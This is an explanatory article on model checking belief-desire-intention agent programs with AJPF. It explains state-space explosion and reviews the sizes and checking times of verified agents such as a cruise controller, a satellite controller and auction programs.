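# State-space explosion and the size limits of verifiable agent programs

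## BDI agent programs and how a model checker examines them

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) program makes the high-level decisions of an autonomous system such as a robot, a satellite or a self-driving car. Its author explicitly writes down what the system may take to be true (beliefs), what it should bring about (desires, or goals) and what it can do in which circumstances (plans). Intentions are the goals the system is currently pursuing, with the steps it has selected for them. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff turned this scheme into a model for software in the early 1990s, drawing on the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on practical reasoning, and a family of programming languages grew out of it. Programs in these languages are called agents because they choose their own actions. The mental terms have technical meanings. For example, a belief is an entry in a store of facts, and an agent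 "believes" something if it is in the store or follows from other entries by a rule.

A BDI program represents the grounds for each choice as discrete facts and rules, so a computer can examine the choices exhaustively. This technique, called model checking, automatically explores every reachable state of a system to decide whether a property holds on all its runs. It gives a definite answer when it finishes, but it does not always finish, because the number of states grows exponentially as a program takes in more information. The BDI programs that researchers have verified this way are small. Researchers do not yet know whether an agent has to be small and limited for anyone to verify it, or whether better tools would remove the restriction.

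### A program with seven plans

*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) gives a short example, an agent for adaptive cruise control that drives a car along a single motorway lane behind another car. The agent is written in a variant of Gwendolen, a BDI language that Dennis and Farwer introduced in *Gwendolen* as a test bed for verification software. They did not intend the language for real programs, but most of the agents later verified with that software are written in it.

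The cruise-control agent receives four percepts, which are discrete facts from the sensors or the environment: `safe` (the gap to the car in front is large enough), `at_speed_limit`, `driver_accelerates` and `driver_brakes`. Separate software derives these facts from continuous measurements, so the agent never handles a distance in metres. The agent adds a belief when the corresponding percept arrives and drops it when the percept lapses. Its only belief rule makes it believe `can_accelerate` if it believes `safe` and does not believe that the driver is accelerating or braking. The agent starts with one goal, `at_speed_limit`, of the type "achieve", which means that the goal stays in force until the agent believes it has reached it.

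The rest of the program is its plan library, the fixed set of plans from which the agent can choose. Every plan has a trigger, a guard and a body. One of the seven looks like this:

`+!at_speed_limit [achieve] : {B can_accelerate} ← perf(accelerate), wait`

Read aloud: "When the agent acquires the goal of being at the speed limit, and if it believes that it can accelerate, then it accelerates and waits." The sign `+!` marks the arrival of a goal, which is the trigger. The guard stands in braces, with B for "believes". The body after the arrow is a list of steps, which Gwendolen programmers call deeds. In plain words the whole library comes to this:

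| Trigger | Guard | Body |
|---|---|---|
| Acquires the goal of being at the speed limit | Believes it can accelerate | Accelerate, then wait |
| Acquires the goal of being at the speed limit | Does not believe it can accelerate | Suspend this intention until it can |
| Comes to believe it is at the speed limit | Believes this, and believes it can accelerate | Maintain speed |
| Ceases to believe it is at the speed limit | Does not believe this, and does not already have the goal | Adopt the goal again |
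| Ceases to believe it is safe | Does not believe it is safe or that the driver is braking | Brake |
| Comes to believe the driver is accelerating | Believes this and believes it is safe; does not believe the driver is braking | Accelerate |
| Comes to believe the driver is braking | Believes this | Brake |

"Does not believe" means that the agent lacks a belief, which is weaker than believing the opposite. If no report about safety arrives, the agent does not believe that it is safe, and neither accelerating plan can start.

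### The reasoning cycle

An interpreter executes such a program by repeating a fixed cycle. In Gwendolen, an intention is a stack of deeds tied to the event that triggered them, and an agent can have several intentions at once. Dennis and Farwer's cycle has six stages. The interpreter selects an intention, collects the plans whose triggers match it and whose guards hold, and picks one (by default the first on the list). It then executes the deed on top of the stack, reads the percepts, and reads any messages from other agents.

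Suppose the car is below the speed limit, the agent believes `safe`, and the driver is touching neither pedal. The interpreter selects the intention with the goal `at_speed_limit`, finds that the plan quoted above applies, puts "accelerate" and "wait" on the stack, and executes "accelerate". It checks the percepts only after this step. If `safe` no longer holds by then, the interpreter creates a new intention to delete that belief. The deletion triggers the fifth plan in the table, and the agent brakes.

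The order of these stages matters for verification. The interpreter tests a guard and executes the plan's first deed in the same pass, without reading percepts in between. It executes later deeds in later passes and does not test the guard again. If the programmer had written "wait" before "accelerate", the agent could have lost the belief `safe` during the wait and accelerated anyway. A reader could easily take the two versions for equivalent.

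### States, runs and a property

A state of the system consists of everything that can change, namely each agent's beliefs, goals and intentions and the condition of the environment. A transition is a step from one state to the next. A run is a sequence of states that begins at the initial state and follows transitions, possibly without end. The state space is the set of all reachable states and the transitions between them. Even the cruise-control agent has a great many runs, since its percepts can come and go in any order. Model checking of this kind assumes that all the runs together contain only finitely many different states, though a run may pass through the same states repeatedly.

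Dennis and colleagues state requirements about runs in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The formula □φ ("always φ") is true at a state in a run if φ holds there and at every later state, and ◇φ ("eventually φ") is true if φ holds there or at some later state. Both can be defined using the more general operator "until", where φ U ψ is true if ψ holds at some state and φ holds at every state before it. "Eventually φ" is then "true until φ", and "always φ" means that "not φ" never holds. A program satisfies a formula when all of its runs do.

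Ordinary temporal logic has no vocabulary for the reasons behind an action. The property language of Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), the model checker that Dennis and colleagues used, therefore adds operators that refer to the inside of an agent. B(ag, f) holds if agent ag believes f, and G(ag, f) if it has f as a goal. I(ag, f) is stronger than G: the agent has the goal and has also selected a plan for it. A(ag, f) holds if the agent has just performed the action f, and P(f) if f is a percept that is true in the environment. The property that they checked on the cruise-control agent reads

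□(A(car, accelerate) → B(car, safe))

or, in words: whenever the agent accelerates, it believes that it is a safe distance from the car in front.

A careful reader can nearly settle this from the table. Of the two plans that accelerate, one has `safe` in its guard, and the other requires `can_accelerate`, which depends on `safe` under the belief rule. It is harder to work out by inspection how the seven plans interact when several intentions are in progress and the percepts change between passes, and the difficulty grows quickly with the size of the plan library.

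### A check, step by step

*Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) describes the layers of the checking software. The bottom layer is Java PathFinder (JPF), a model checker for Java programs. It runs a program inside a virtual machine that can record a state, continue, and later return to that state to try something else. The layer above it is the Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL), a library of Java classes for belief bases, plan libraries, intentions and the usual rules of reasoning cycles. Programmers use the AIL to build interpreters for BDI languages, including Gwendolen. AJPF extends JPF with the property language and connects it to these interpreters. Earlier work had encoded one agent language by hand in a model checker's input notation, and the layered design avoids repeating that work for each new language, which would have been tedious and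 prone to error.

To check the cruise-control agent, the person doing the verification first writes a small Java environment that replaces the road and radar by sending the agent random percepts. Each of the four percepts is either present or absent, which gives sixteen combinations. Dennis and colleagues included the strange combination in which the driver brakes and accelerates at once, because a faulty sensor might report it. The environment draws a new combination each time the agent acts.

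JPF treats every random draw as a branching point and explores each possible outcome, whereas ordinary execution produces only one. It follows one outcome as far as it leads, backtracks to the draw, and follows the next, until none remain. When it reaches a state it has already visited, it backtracks immediately, because the search already covers everything beyond that state. This lets a finite search handle runs that never end.

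AJPF searches for a run that breaks the requirement, so it negates the formula. The negated formula is true of any run in which the agent eventually accelerates without believing `safe`. AJPF converts this formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that reads an infinite run state by state and accepts it if the machine passes through a marked state infinitely often. Two states are enough here. The automaton stays in its starting state until it reads a program state in which the agent has just accelerated without the belief, then moves to the marked state and stays there permanently.

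AJPF then explores the program and the automaton together as a product automaton, in which each state pairs one program state with one automaton state. Whenever the interpreter reaches a new state that matters for the verification, it signals the checker, and the automaton takes a step. The interpreter's designer decides at which points in the reasoning cycle this happens. If the search finds a run that the automaton accepts, that run violates the property, and the path to it is a counterexample that the programmer can replay. In the faulty version with "wait" first, for example, `safe` could arrive, the agent could select the plan and wait, and `safe` could lapse before the agent accelerates. If the search exhausts all the pairs without finding an accepted run, the property holds on every run. Dennis and colleagues proved the property for the agent as they wrote it.

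Requirements containing "eventually" take a little more work to check, since no finite part of a run can rule out the required event happening later. Because the state space is finite, an endless run must revisit some states, so the checker looks for a path into a loop on which the event never occurs.

AJPF comes in a package called MCAPL (Model-Checking Agent Programming Languages). *The MCAPL Framework Manual 2024* (Dennis, 2024) shows the output of a check on a small tutorial program. The check took 14 seconds and reported "no errors detected". The search arrived at 2,055 new states and arrived 210 times at a state it had already visited. It backtracked once after each of these arrivals, for a total of 2,265 times.

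### Programs, models, proofs and tests

JPF and AJPF are called program model checkers because they execute the program itself. Conventional model checkers instead work on a separate model of the system that someone has written in the checker's own notation. This model can leave out whatever seems irrelevant, and checking it is typically much faster. However, someone also has to check that the model matches the program, and check again whenever the code changes.

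Testing also runs the real program, but only on cases that somebody chose or a generator produced. It is quick and can reveal errors, but it cannot show that none are left. In theorem proving, the verifier describes the system in logic and derives the property from that description. This can cover infinitely many cases, but it usually needs an expert and is only partly automatic. Dennis and colleagues (2011) chose model checking because it is exhaustive and automatic, accepting that it takes a lot of time and memory.

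There is some evidence that exhaustive checking finds problems that testing misses. Dennis and colleagues also checked a satellite-control agent that the team had already tested in simulation and on a physical test rig. Model checking still found situations that the agent's plans did not cover, such as a report of a newly broken thruster arriving after the agent had abandoned its manoeuvre. The team added plans to cover them.

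One current project uses nearly all of these methods side by side. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, June 2026), a workshop report, lists program model checking, runtime verification and simulation among the techniques for a robot that inspects nuclear facilities. Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) describe the model checking, which they carried out with AJPF, in *Safe-ROS*. Conventional, unverified software steers the robot, and a Gwendolen agent monitors it. The agent has a single plan, which is to perform the action `stop_moving` and add the belief `stopped` when it comes to believe `too_close`. Another component, written in Python, gives the agent's stop signal priority over the steering commands. Benjumea and colleagues modelled this component by hand in Dafny, a language with a built-in automatic prover, and proved that the component lets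 only zero-velocity commands through while a stop request is active. They then tested the whole robot in simulation and in a laboratory.

The tool is in use, but by a fairly small group. Dennis, who created Gwendolen with Farwer, co-wrote *Safe-ROS* with two others, and *Safe-ROS* describes the language's user community as relatively small. The 2024 release of MCAPL still needs Java 8, which dates from 2014, because its bundled copy of JPF does not work with later versions.

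The project also exposes two weak points. The original requirement was that the robot must stop immediately when an obstacle is within 5 centimetres. AJPF's property language has no clock and no operator for "at the next moment", so the checker was given a looser property, that whenever the agent believes `too_close`, it will eventually believe `stopped`. An agent that stopped a minute late would pass. The second weak point is the random environment. The code that Benjumea and colleagues print for it supplies the percept `stopped` at random but never supplies `too_close`. Unless `too_close` reaches the agent by some other route, the agent never believes it, and the property is true only because its condition never arises. The printed code is an excerpt, and the full version may well supply the percept. Still, anyone who relies on such a result needs to read the environment's code as closely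 as the agent's.

### Why certifiers care, and what they get

Dennis and colleagues prefer program model checking partly because regulators and certifiers must judge the implemented system, and a proof about a model needs a further argument to show that it applies to that system. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) makes the same point about the nuclear industry. It also cites principles for autonomous robots, written with staff of the United Kingdom's nuclear regulator, under which autonomous components should be "as transparent and verifiable as possible". AJPF checks the code that the agent will run in operation, but does so beforehand, so it does not slow the agent down. This advantage is limited to the code being checked, which in the inspection robot excludes the operating system, the messaging software and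 the sensor processing.

The guarantee also concerns the agent's decisions, given its beliefs. Dennis and colleagues prove statements of the form □B(ag, ¬bad), meaning that the agent always believes that nothing bad is the case, rather than □¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. They do this deliberately, because a proof about the world needs a model of the world, and the assumptions in such a model tend to be hidden in its code, where the people who rely on the result will not see them. A proof about beliefs can keep these assumptions explicit, as separate statements that somebody else has to establish. They add that in many of these systems engineers already trust the control software, and the doubt is about whether the agent will decide as a human operator would have done with the same information.

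In the cruise-control case, one such separate statement is that `safe` is true when the agent believes it. The distance rule behind that percept comes from Sarah Loos and colleagues, who used a theorem prover to prove that cars following it do not collide. Together, the two results cover a good deal, as long as the measurements are right. If the radar misses the car in front and the software reports `safe`, the agent may accelerate into that car even though the property AJPF verified still holds.

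The gap is even clearer in the inspection robot. Its agent believes `stopped` because the plan adds that belief right after sending the stop signal, without measuring the wheels. The agent would still believe it if the motors did not respond. The only evidence that the motors do respond comes from laboratory trials, in which Benjumea and colleagues moved obstacles into the robot's path and it stopped every time.

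## State-space explosion in an agent program

A state is made up of beliefs, intentions and environmental conditions. If these parts can vary independently, the number of combinations is the product of the number of values each can take, so every further part multiplies the total. Three on-off facts have 8 combinations, ten have 1,024, and thirty have more than a billion. Computer scientists call this growth state-space explosion. Bordini, Dennis and colleagues describe it in *Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Programs* as a problem for model checking in any area of application, with the state space growing exponentially as the system grows linearly.

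The product is an upper bound, since a program may never reach most of the combinations. Four things increase the number of states an agent program does reach: the percepts, the number of agents running at once, the range of values in the agents' data, and the formula being checked. Their effects multiply, so doubling the percept combinations and tripling the agents' configurations can give six times as many states.

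### Percepts

The cruise-control agent's four on-off percepts give 2⁴ = 16 combinations at each random draw, and n such percepts give 2ⁿ. Suppose the programmer wants the agent to take account of the road surface, the lane markings and the neighbouring cars, and the list grows to ten percepts or to twenty:

| On-off percepts | Combinations at each draw | Sequences of three draws | Transitions from any combination to any other |
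|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 4,096 | 256 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1.1 billion | about 1 million |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | about 1.1 trillion |

The checker does less work than the number of sequences suggests, because after a few draws the agent is often back in a state that the search has already covered, and the checker then backtracks. But it still has to try every outcome of a draw from every state in which a draw takes place. If the agent can act under all 2ⁿ combinations, and any combination can follow any other, there are 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ transitions, as shown in the last column. A program model checker has to run the agent's code for each one.

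Percepts that exclude one another add fewer combinations. If the driver could never brake and accelerate at once, the cruise-control agent would have 12 combinations instead of 16. Percepts with parameters add more, as in the satellite agent, where a single percept name covers eight possible positions.

### Several agents at once

When several agents run together, the checker must also consider the order in which they take turns. AJPF runs each agent in its own thread, and a turn is normally one full pass through the reasoning cycle. Bordini and colleagues point out that even a program with a single agent has two threads, because the environment runs in the second. Two agents that take l turns each can interleave them in (2l)!/(l!)² ways, which is 252 for five turns each and 184,756 for ten. Three agents that take five turns each can interleave them in 756,756 ways.

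The number of states need not grow that fast. If a state records only how many turns each agent has taken, two agents with five turns each have 6 × 6 = 36 joint states, and three have 216. This is still exponential in the number of agents, but far below the number of orders. The saving shrinks when the state also depends on the order of turns, as it usually does in systems of communicating agents. For example, an auctioneer's state depends on which bidder's bid it has received.

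In their 2011 paper on AJPF, Dennis and colleagues found that the number of states rose exponentially with the number of agents in two kinds of Gwendolen program. In the contract-net programs, a manager with one or two goals contacts the other agents in turn. An agent volunteers if it can do the job, and the manager accepts the first offer. In the auction programs, each bidder sends a bid to an auctioneer, which announces the highest bidder as the winner. They added agents one at a time, up to six in the contract net, and checked one property each time. For the contract net, the property was that the manager eventually believes it has achieved all its goals. For the auction, it was that the highest bidder eventually believes it has won.

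Webster, Dennis and Fisher (2009), in *Model-Checking Auctions, Coalitions and Trust*, had already published exact counts for the basic auction and the same property:

| Agents | States | Increase | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 auctioneer, 2 bidders | 44 | | 55 seconds |
| 1 auctioneer, 3 bidders | 265 | 6.0 times | 6 minutes 58 seconds |
| 1 auctioneer, 4 bidders | 1,706 | 6.4 times | 1 hour 6 minutes |

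These agents are about as simple as agents can be. A bidder has two plans, one for storing what other agents tell it and one for sending its bid, and the bidding happens only once. Yet each additional bidder multiplied the number of states by about six. Three measurements are too few to establish how the number of states grows, and the factor was rising slightly. If it stayed between 6.0 and 6.4, an auction with ten agents would have between 13 million and 18 million states.

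More elaborate behaviour also adds states. In one variant, a bidder that has lost can form a coalition with another bidder, pooling their money to try again. Allowing a second coalition raised the count from 429 states to 903 with three bidders, and from 2,496 to 6,728 with four. Adding the fourth bidder raised the count more than adding the second coalition in every version that Webster and colleagues compared.

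### Data values

The auction also stays small because each bidder's program fixes its bid at 100, 150 or 200. If three bidders could each choose among these amounts, the checker would have 27 auctions to explore. With a hundred possible amounts, it would have a million. The plans would hardly change, since a plan can contain a variable that stands for any amount.

The same thing happens when percepts carry numbers. If the cruise-control agent received the gap to the car in front, in whole metres from 0 to 200, instead of `safe` or nothing, that percept would have 201 values instead of two, and each draw would have 1,608 outcomes instead of 16. In their work on autonomous systems, Dennis and colleagues consider the number of sensor values a more important limit on how far the method scales than the number of sensors.

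In one example, two robots clear rubbish from a 5 by 5 grid. Two pieces of rubbish lie at random, and each can be on any of the 25 squares, so there are up to 625 starting arrangements.

Data can also make the state space infinite, and the search relies on it being finite. Suppose a programmer adds a counter that goes up by one in every reasoning cycle, perhaps to collect statistics. States that were identical before now differ in the counter, so a run that used to loop back to an earlier state keeps producing new states forever.

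### The formula under examination

Because AJPF explores the program together with the property's automaton, the size of the search depends on the property as well as the program. To see how much, Dennis and colleagues kept one program fixed, a contract net with three agents bidding to achieve one goal g, and checked six formulas on it. Agent 1 is the manager here:

| Formula | In words | States |
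|---|---|---|
| ◇(G(ag2, g) ∨ G(ag3, g)) | Eventually agent 2 or agent 3 has the goal g | 79 |
| ◇(I(ag2, g) ∨ I(ag3, g)) | Eventually agent 2 or agent 3 intends g | 79 |
| ◇P(g) | Eventually g is true in the environment | 106 |
| ◇B(ag1, g) | Eventually agent 1 believes g | 152 |
| □(G(ag2, g) → ◇A(ag2, g)) | Whenever agent 2 has the goal g, it eventually performs g | 281 |
| □(G(ag3, respond(g, ag1)) → ◇(B(ag2, award(g)) ∨ A(ag3, a))) | Whenever agent 3 has the goal of responding to agent 1 about g, eventually agent 2 believes it has the contract or agent 3 performs a | 294 |

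The largest count is 3.7 times the smallest, for the same program. Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the temporal operators. Whether a formula mentions beliefs, goals or intentions makes little difference, because the automaton treats each of these as simply true or false in a state. Formulas that combine "or" with "eventually" have the largest counts. The last two formulas are of this kind, since "if p, then eventually q" means "not p, or eventually q".

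The spread among the first four probably has a second cause. Webster and colleagues mention that AJPF stops following a run once the property has come true and is certain to remain satisfied, so an "eventually" formula takes fewer states to check if the event comes early. In a contract net, an agent first adopts the goal, then achieves it, and the manager can learn of it only after that. The counts rise in the same order, from 79 to 106 to 152. The auctions with coalitions fit the same explanation. In the smallest version, checking that a bidder eventually adopts the goal of forming a coalition took 234 states, and checking that it eventually believes it has won took 429. With an "always" formula, the checker cannot stop early in this way and has to follow every run until it ends or repeats.

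A few hundred states are harmless, but the automaton can also grow exponentially with the length of the formula. This happens easily when a requirement holds only under assumptions. For an assumption of the form "whenever the agent does a, b eventually follows", the automaton has to record whether b is still due after an a. With k such assumptions, the usual construction can produce a separate state for every combination of b's still due, or 2ᵏ in all.

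Dennis and colleagues had this problem with the satellite agent, which has three thrusters. They wanted to prove that the agent eventually holds its position, assuming for each thruster that switching fuel lines clears the fault and that no fault forces the agent to give up. With these assumptions for all three thrusters, the automaton, which is built before the search of the agent's own behaviour begins, became too large to construct in a reasonable time. They therefore checked the property with faults in only one thruster.

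### Program length, states and paths

The size of an agent program can mean its length in plans or lines, the number of states (distinct configurations) it can reach, or the number of paths execution can take through those states. An argument about one of these measures does not necessarily apply to the others.

The length of an agent program is a poor guide to its number of states. In two of the auctions with five agents, a bidder forms coalitions only with agents it trusts. Its trust is fixed in the simpler auction. In the other, it loses trust in a partner after a failed coalition, which requires one more plan, yet Webster and colleagues counted 2,065 states for both. Adding a bidder to the basic auction adds only two very short plans but multiplies the number of states by six.

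The number of paths can exceed the number of states by just as much. Suppose an agent makes twenty choices in a row, each between two actions, and keeps no record of what it chose. The two branches meet again after every choice, so there are only 61 states (21 meeting points and 40 states in between) but 2²⁰ paths, more than a million. If the agent stores each choice as a belief, the branches no longer meet, and the number of states also grows exponentially with the number of choices.

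State counts also depend on the tool. Dennis and colleagues report that the two rubbish-clearing robots produced 333,413 states in the model checker Spin and 236,946 in JPF, both with an earlier encoding, and 23,655 in AJPF for the same property. The tools differ in how finely they divide execution into states, so counts are most informative when they come from one tool, as in the auction experiment.

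The number of paths through a BDI program can be alarmingly large. In *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, Winikoff and Cranefield (2014) asked whether testing could be thorough enough for these programs, taking as their standard a test suite that covers every path. They modelled a program as a tree in which goals and plans alternate. A goal succeeds if one of its plans succeeds, and a plan succeeds if all its actions and sub-goals succeed in sequence. If a plan fails, the agent tries another plan for the same goal, and the goal fails only when no untried plan is left. Many BDI platforms handle failure this way.

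A goal with two plans, A and B, each consisting of one action, has two successful paths if the agent can try only one plan, one where A works and one where B works. If the agent can try the other plan after the first fails, the goal has four successful paths, because A can also fail before B works and B can fail before A works. The goal can then fail in two ways, since A and B can fail in either order.

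Now use such goals as building blocks. A larger plan consists of an action, a sub-goal, another action, another sub-goal and a final action. Each sub-goal can succeed in four ways, so the plan can succeed in 4 × 4 = 16. It can fail in 31 ways: 1 at the first action, 2 at the first sub-goal, 4 at the second action, 8 at the second sub-goal and 16 at the last action. A goal with two plans of this kind has 2 × 16 paths on which the first plan works and 2 × 31 × 16 on which the first fails and the second works, for a total of 1,024. One more layer gives the following:

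| Layers of goals | Plans in the tree | Successful paths without a second try | Successful paths with a second try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 42 | 128 | about 6.3 × 10¹² |

The three-layer tree also has about 1.8 × 10¹³ paths that fail. The highest count Winikoff and Cranefield report is about 3 × 10¹⁸⁴ successful paths, for a tree with 471 plans. Without failure handling, that tree would have about 10 billion successful paths. They had not expected failure handling to matter so much.

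Failure handling also makes these agents robust, so a programmer who removed it to reduce the number of paths would get a much less reliable agent. Suppose each action fails 5 per cent of the time in a three-layer tree with three plans per goal and three sub-goals per plan. The main goal then fails in 72 per cent of attempts without failure handling and in 0.81 per cent with it.

The counts rest on assumptions that Winikoff and Cranefield themselves call unrealistic. Every goal has the same number of applicable plans, every plan above the bottom layer has the same number of sub-goals, and all branches are equally deep. Any action can fail at any time, so the total includes paths on which nearly everything goes wrong. In the two-layer tree, only 426 of the 2,946 successful and failed paths contain at most two failures. The model also leaves out parallel sub-goals, goals with no applicable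 plan, and the values of variables, which lowers the counts.

Covering every path is also the most demanding standard a tester could choose. Winikoff (2017), in *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, repeated the analysis for branch coverage, which requires only that the tests together use every branch at least once. The tree with 42 plans then needs 141 tests instead of more than 10¹³. That is feasible, but still more than the maximum of 122 for a conventional program with 62 statements and a typical amount of exception handling. Branch coverage is usually regarded as the minimum, and it may be too little for agents because what a plan does can depend on what the agent did before.

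A model checker has to cover every reachable state, including differences in stored history that branch coverage ignores, but it does not have to follow every path separately, so neither number measures the size of its task. The cruise-control agent, for example, has infinitely many runs because its percepts can change in endlessly many patterns, yet AJPF searched its whole state space. Winikoff and Cranefield's figures are strong evidence that nobody can test a BDI program on every path, but much weaker evidence about how many states a checker would have to cover, because the paths in their trees may share most of their states or hardly any, depending on what the agent stores.

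### What complexity theory establishes

The time and memory needed for model checking in linear temporal logic grow with the length of the input, at a rate that depends on the form in which the checker receives the system.

If the input is the state space itself, written out as a list of all states and transitions, the time needed is linear in the length of the list and exponential in the length of the formula. The product automaton contains at most one pair for each program state and each state of the formula's automaton, and a search needs to process each pair and its outgoing transitions only a fixed number of times. The time is exponential in the length of the formula because the formula's automaton can have exponentially many states in that length. Since most requirements are short, the length of the list usually accounts for most of the time, though the three thrusters were an exception.

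In practice, the input is a program rather than such a list, and a program describes its state space compactly. The cruise-control agent's program, for example, has seven plans and four percepts. A running time that is linear in the number of states can therefore be exponential in the length of the program. For programs whose variables all have fixed finite ranges, the problem is PSPACE-complete. This means that a computer can solve it with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, if time is unlimited, and that it is at least as hard as every other problem that can be solved this way.

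A program with n on-off variables may have 2ⁿ states, but each takes only n digits to write down, so an algorithm can search for a bad run without storing the whole state space. This saves memory but takes more time. A program with n variables can also simulate any computation that fits into n cells of memory, so a method that checked all such programs quickly would also solve every other problem in PSPACE quickly. All known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case, and theorists generally expect that no algorithm can avoid this.

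If the program's memory has no fixed limit, the problem becomes undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives a correct answer for every program and every property. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no general method can determine whether a computation will ever stop. BDI languages with Prolog-style rules, including Gwendolen, have no such limit. Their beliefs can contain expressions of any length, and a plan can respond to a new belief by adding a longer one. AJPF avoids this undecidability by assuming that the program it checks reaches only finitely many states. If the assumption is false, the search may never end.

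These theorems concern whole classes of programs. If the theorists' expectation is right, PSPACE-completeness implies that some programs are very hard to check, but not that a particular program or the typical agent program is one of them. The hard cases in the proofs are programs built to imitate arbitrary computations, and few cruise controls are written that way. Similarly, undecidability rules out a method that works for every program, but nearly every useful program could still have an easy proof.

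If the cruise-control agent also had sixteen percepts about the weather and the radio, an explicit search would have to consider over a million combinations at each draw. Yet it would be no harder to establish that the car accelerates only when the agent believes `safe`, because both plans that accelerate would still require that belief and neither refers to the weather. A person can see this in a minute, and a tool that could discard irrelevant percepts could exploit it too.

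A program of the same length can also be hard to verify. An agent might have twenty percepts and a single plan whose guard combines them in one long logical condition. That condition can encode a puzzle, such as a timetable with many conflicting constraints, so that deciding whether the agent ever acts means deciding whether the puzzle has a solution. A computer can try every combination of twenty percepts, but with two hundred it would have to exploit some structure in the particular puzzle. The two agents have the same number of percepts and the same number of combinations at each draw, but their guards depend on the percepts in different ways, which a worst-case theorem doesn't take into account.

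## How large the verified programs were

A worst-case theorem does not show how hard a particular agent program is to check, so the published verifications are the best evidence of what AJPF can handle. The satellite study by Dennis and colleagues is the most informative because it reports the number of states and the time for eleven checks, and because the program already existed when the team decided to verify it. Many of the other agents are examples that researchers wrote to demonstrate a method.

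### The satellite agent

The agent controls one of several small satellites that fly in formation in a low orbit. Each satellite circles the Earth in about 90 minutes and is in view of a ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes per pass, so it has to deal with many problems by itself. The agent learns which position to take in the formation, gets a route from a separate program, follows it, and then holds the position. Each of its three thrusters has two fuel lines. If a line breaks, the agent switches to the other one. If the thruster fails again, the agent abandons the manoeuvre and informs the formation's lead agent.

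The team wrote this program for a satellite control project, without verification in mind. They tested it in simulation, where an agent they called a "gremlin" inserted hardware failures at chosen points, and on a laboratory rig, where they physically moved the satellites off course. They used model checking only after these tests.

The printed program has 21 plans, including two that the team added after model checking. One deletes any belief that a thruster is fixed if the thruster breaks after the agent has abandoned the manoeuvre. The other makes the agent abandon the manoeuvre if a thruster breaks again after a repair. Both gaps appeared when information changed particularly fast. A gremlin that causes failures at preset points can easily miss such timing.

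The count of 21 leaves out some code. The listing omits the initial beliefs and goals and some plans for starting up and cleaning up. About a dozen more plans belong to a separate layer that turns sensor readings into facts, such as reporting a thruster as broken when its fuel line pressure falls below 1. The checker never ran this layer. Instead, Dennis and colleagues read its code to find every fact it could report to the agent, and wrote an environment that supplies such facts at random.

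The environment could supply four kinds of fact: the satellite is close to a position (eight positions), a thruster is broken (three thrusters), a thruster is using a certain fuel line (three thrusters with two lines each), and a route to a position is ready (eight positions). That makes 25 facts. If each could be present or absent independently, every draw would have 2²⁵ outcomes, or about 34 million. Most of the checks therefore restricted the facts. In the simplest checks, the environment could supply only two, both about the middle position in a line of satellites.

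The next table lists all eleven checks. The second column gives the largest number of combinations that the permitted facts and messages allow at each draw.

| What could vary | Combinations | Property | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Satellite:** being close to the middle position, having a route there | 4 | If requests for a route succeed and journeys succeed, it eventually believes it is holding the position | 33 | 10 s |
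| The same | 4 | If journeys succeed, it eventually believes it is in position, or it never believes it has a route | 33 | 10 s |
| The same, plus a fault in the x thruster and that thruster's fuel line | 16 | If routes, journeys and repairs of the x thruster succeed, it eventually believes it is holding the position | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| The same for all three thrusters | 256 | If requests for a route succeed, it eventually believes it is holding the position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
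| No faults, but two kinds of message from the leader | 16 | If routes and journeys succeed, it eventually believes it has told the leader that it is in position | 472 | 3 min 34 s |
| The same | 16 | It tells the leader this only if it believes it | 472 | 3 min 15 s |
| **Leader:** reports from four satellites that they are in position | 16 | If all four respond, it eventually believes the line is complete | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
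| The same | 16 | It never believes it has given one satellite two positions | 1,563 | 10 min 53 s |
| The same | 16 | It never believes it has given two satellites the same position | 1,563 | 10 min 53 s |
| The same, with a change from a square to a line | 16 | If all four respond, it eventually believes the square is complete | 1,892 | 29 min 58 s |
| The same | 16 | If all four respond, a line eventually follows the square | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

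The first six checks ran essentially the same 21 plans, yet the largest has about 500 times as many states as the smallest. The number of combinations doesn't fully explain the number of states either, since checks with 16 combinations range from 472 states to 3,333. Checking time doesn't closely follow the number of states. The leader's 3,333 states took 65 minutes, and the satellite's 16,609 took 78.

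The rows about thrusters don't isolate the effect of adding a thruster, because their formulas also differ. The check with one faulty thruster assumes that requests for a route succeed, that journeys succeed, that switching the fuel line clears the fault, and that no fault in this thruster makes the agent give up. The check with three faulty thrusters assumes only that requests for a route succeed. The increase would probably have been steeper if both checks had used the same formula.

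The table does not include the most realistic requirement, that the satellite eventually holds its position even if any of the three thrusters needs a repair. Its formula would have eight assumptions, and its automaton was too large to build. The team proved a much weaker property for three faulty thrusters. An agent that noticed a broken thruster and did nothing about it would satisfy that property.

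The leader's program has 11 plans in the printed listing, which Dennis and colleagues simplified from the code they checked. It assigns the positions, tells the satellites to begin and waits for their reports. The team never ran the leader and its four followers together in the checker. They used random messages in place of the followers when checking the leader, and in place of the leader when checking a follower. For efficiency, they also ruled out thruster failures in all these checks.

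### Other agents, from 2009 to 2025

The contract-net programs have more plans than the satellite agent if one counts repeated plans. Dennis and colleagues' 2011 paper prints the code for three agents, which have 36 plans in total. Only 12 of these are distinct, because each agent has the same 12 plans and the agents differ only in their names, goals and initial beliefs. The printed version has two goals, whereas the counts of 79 to 294 states come from a version with one.

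The most elaborate auction in the same appendix, the one with changing trust, has 22 plans. The auctioneer has 8, the bidder that forms coalitions has 5, and three other bidders each have the same 3. Webster and colleagues had counted 2,065 states for this auction.

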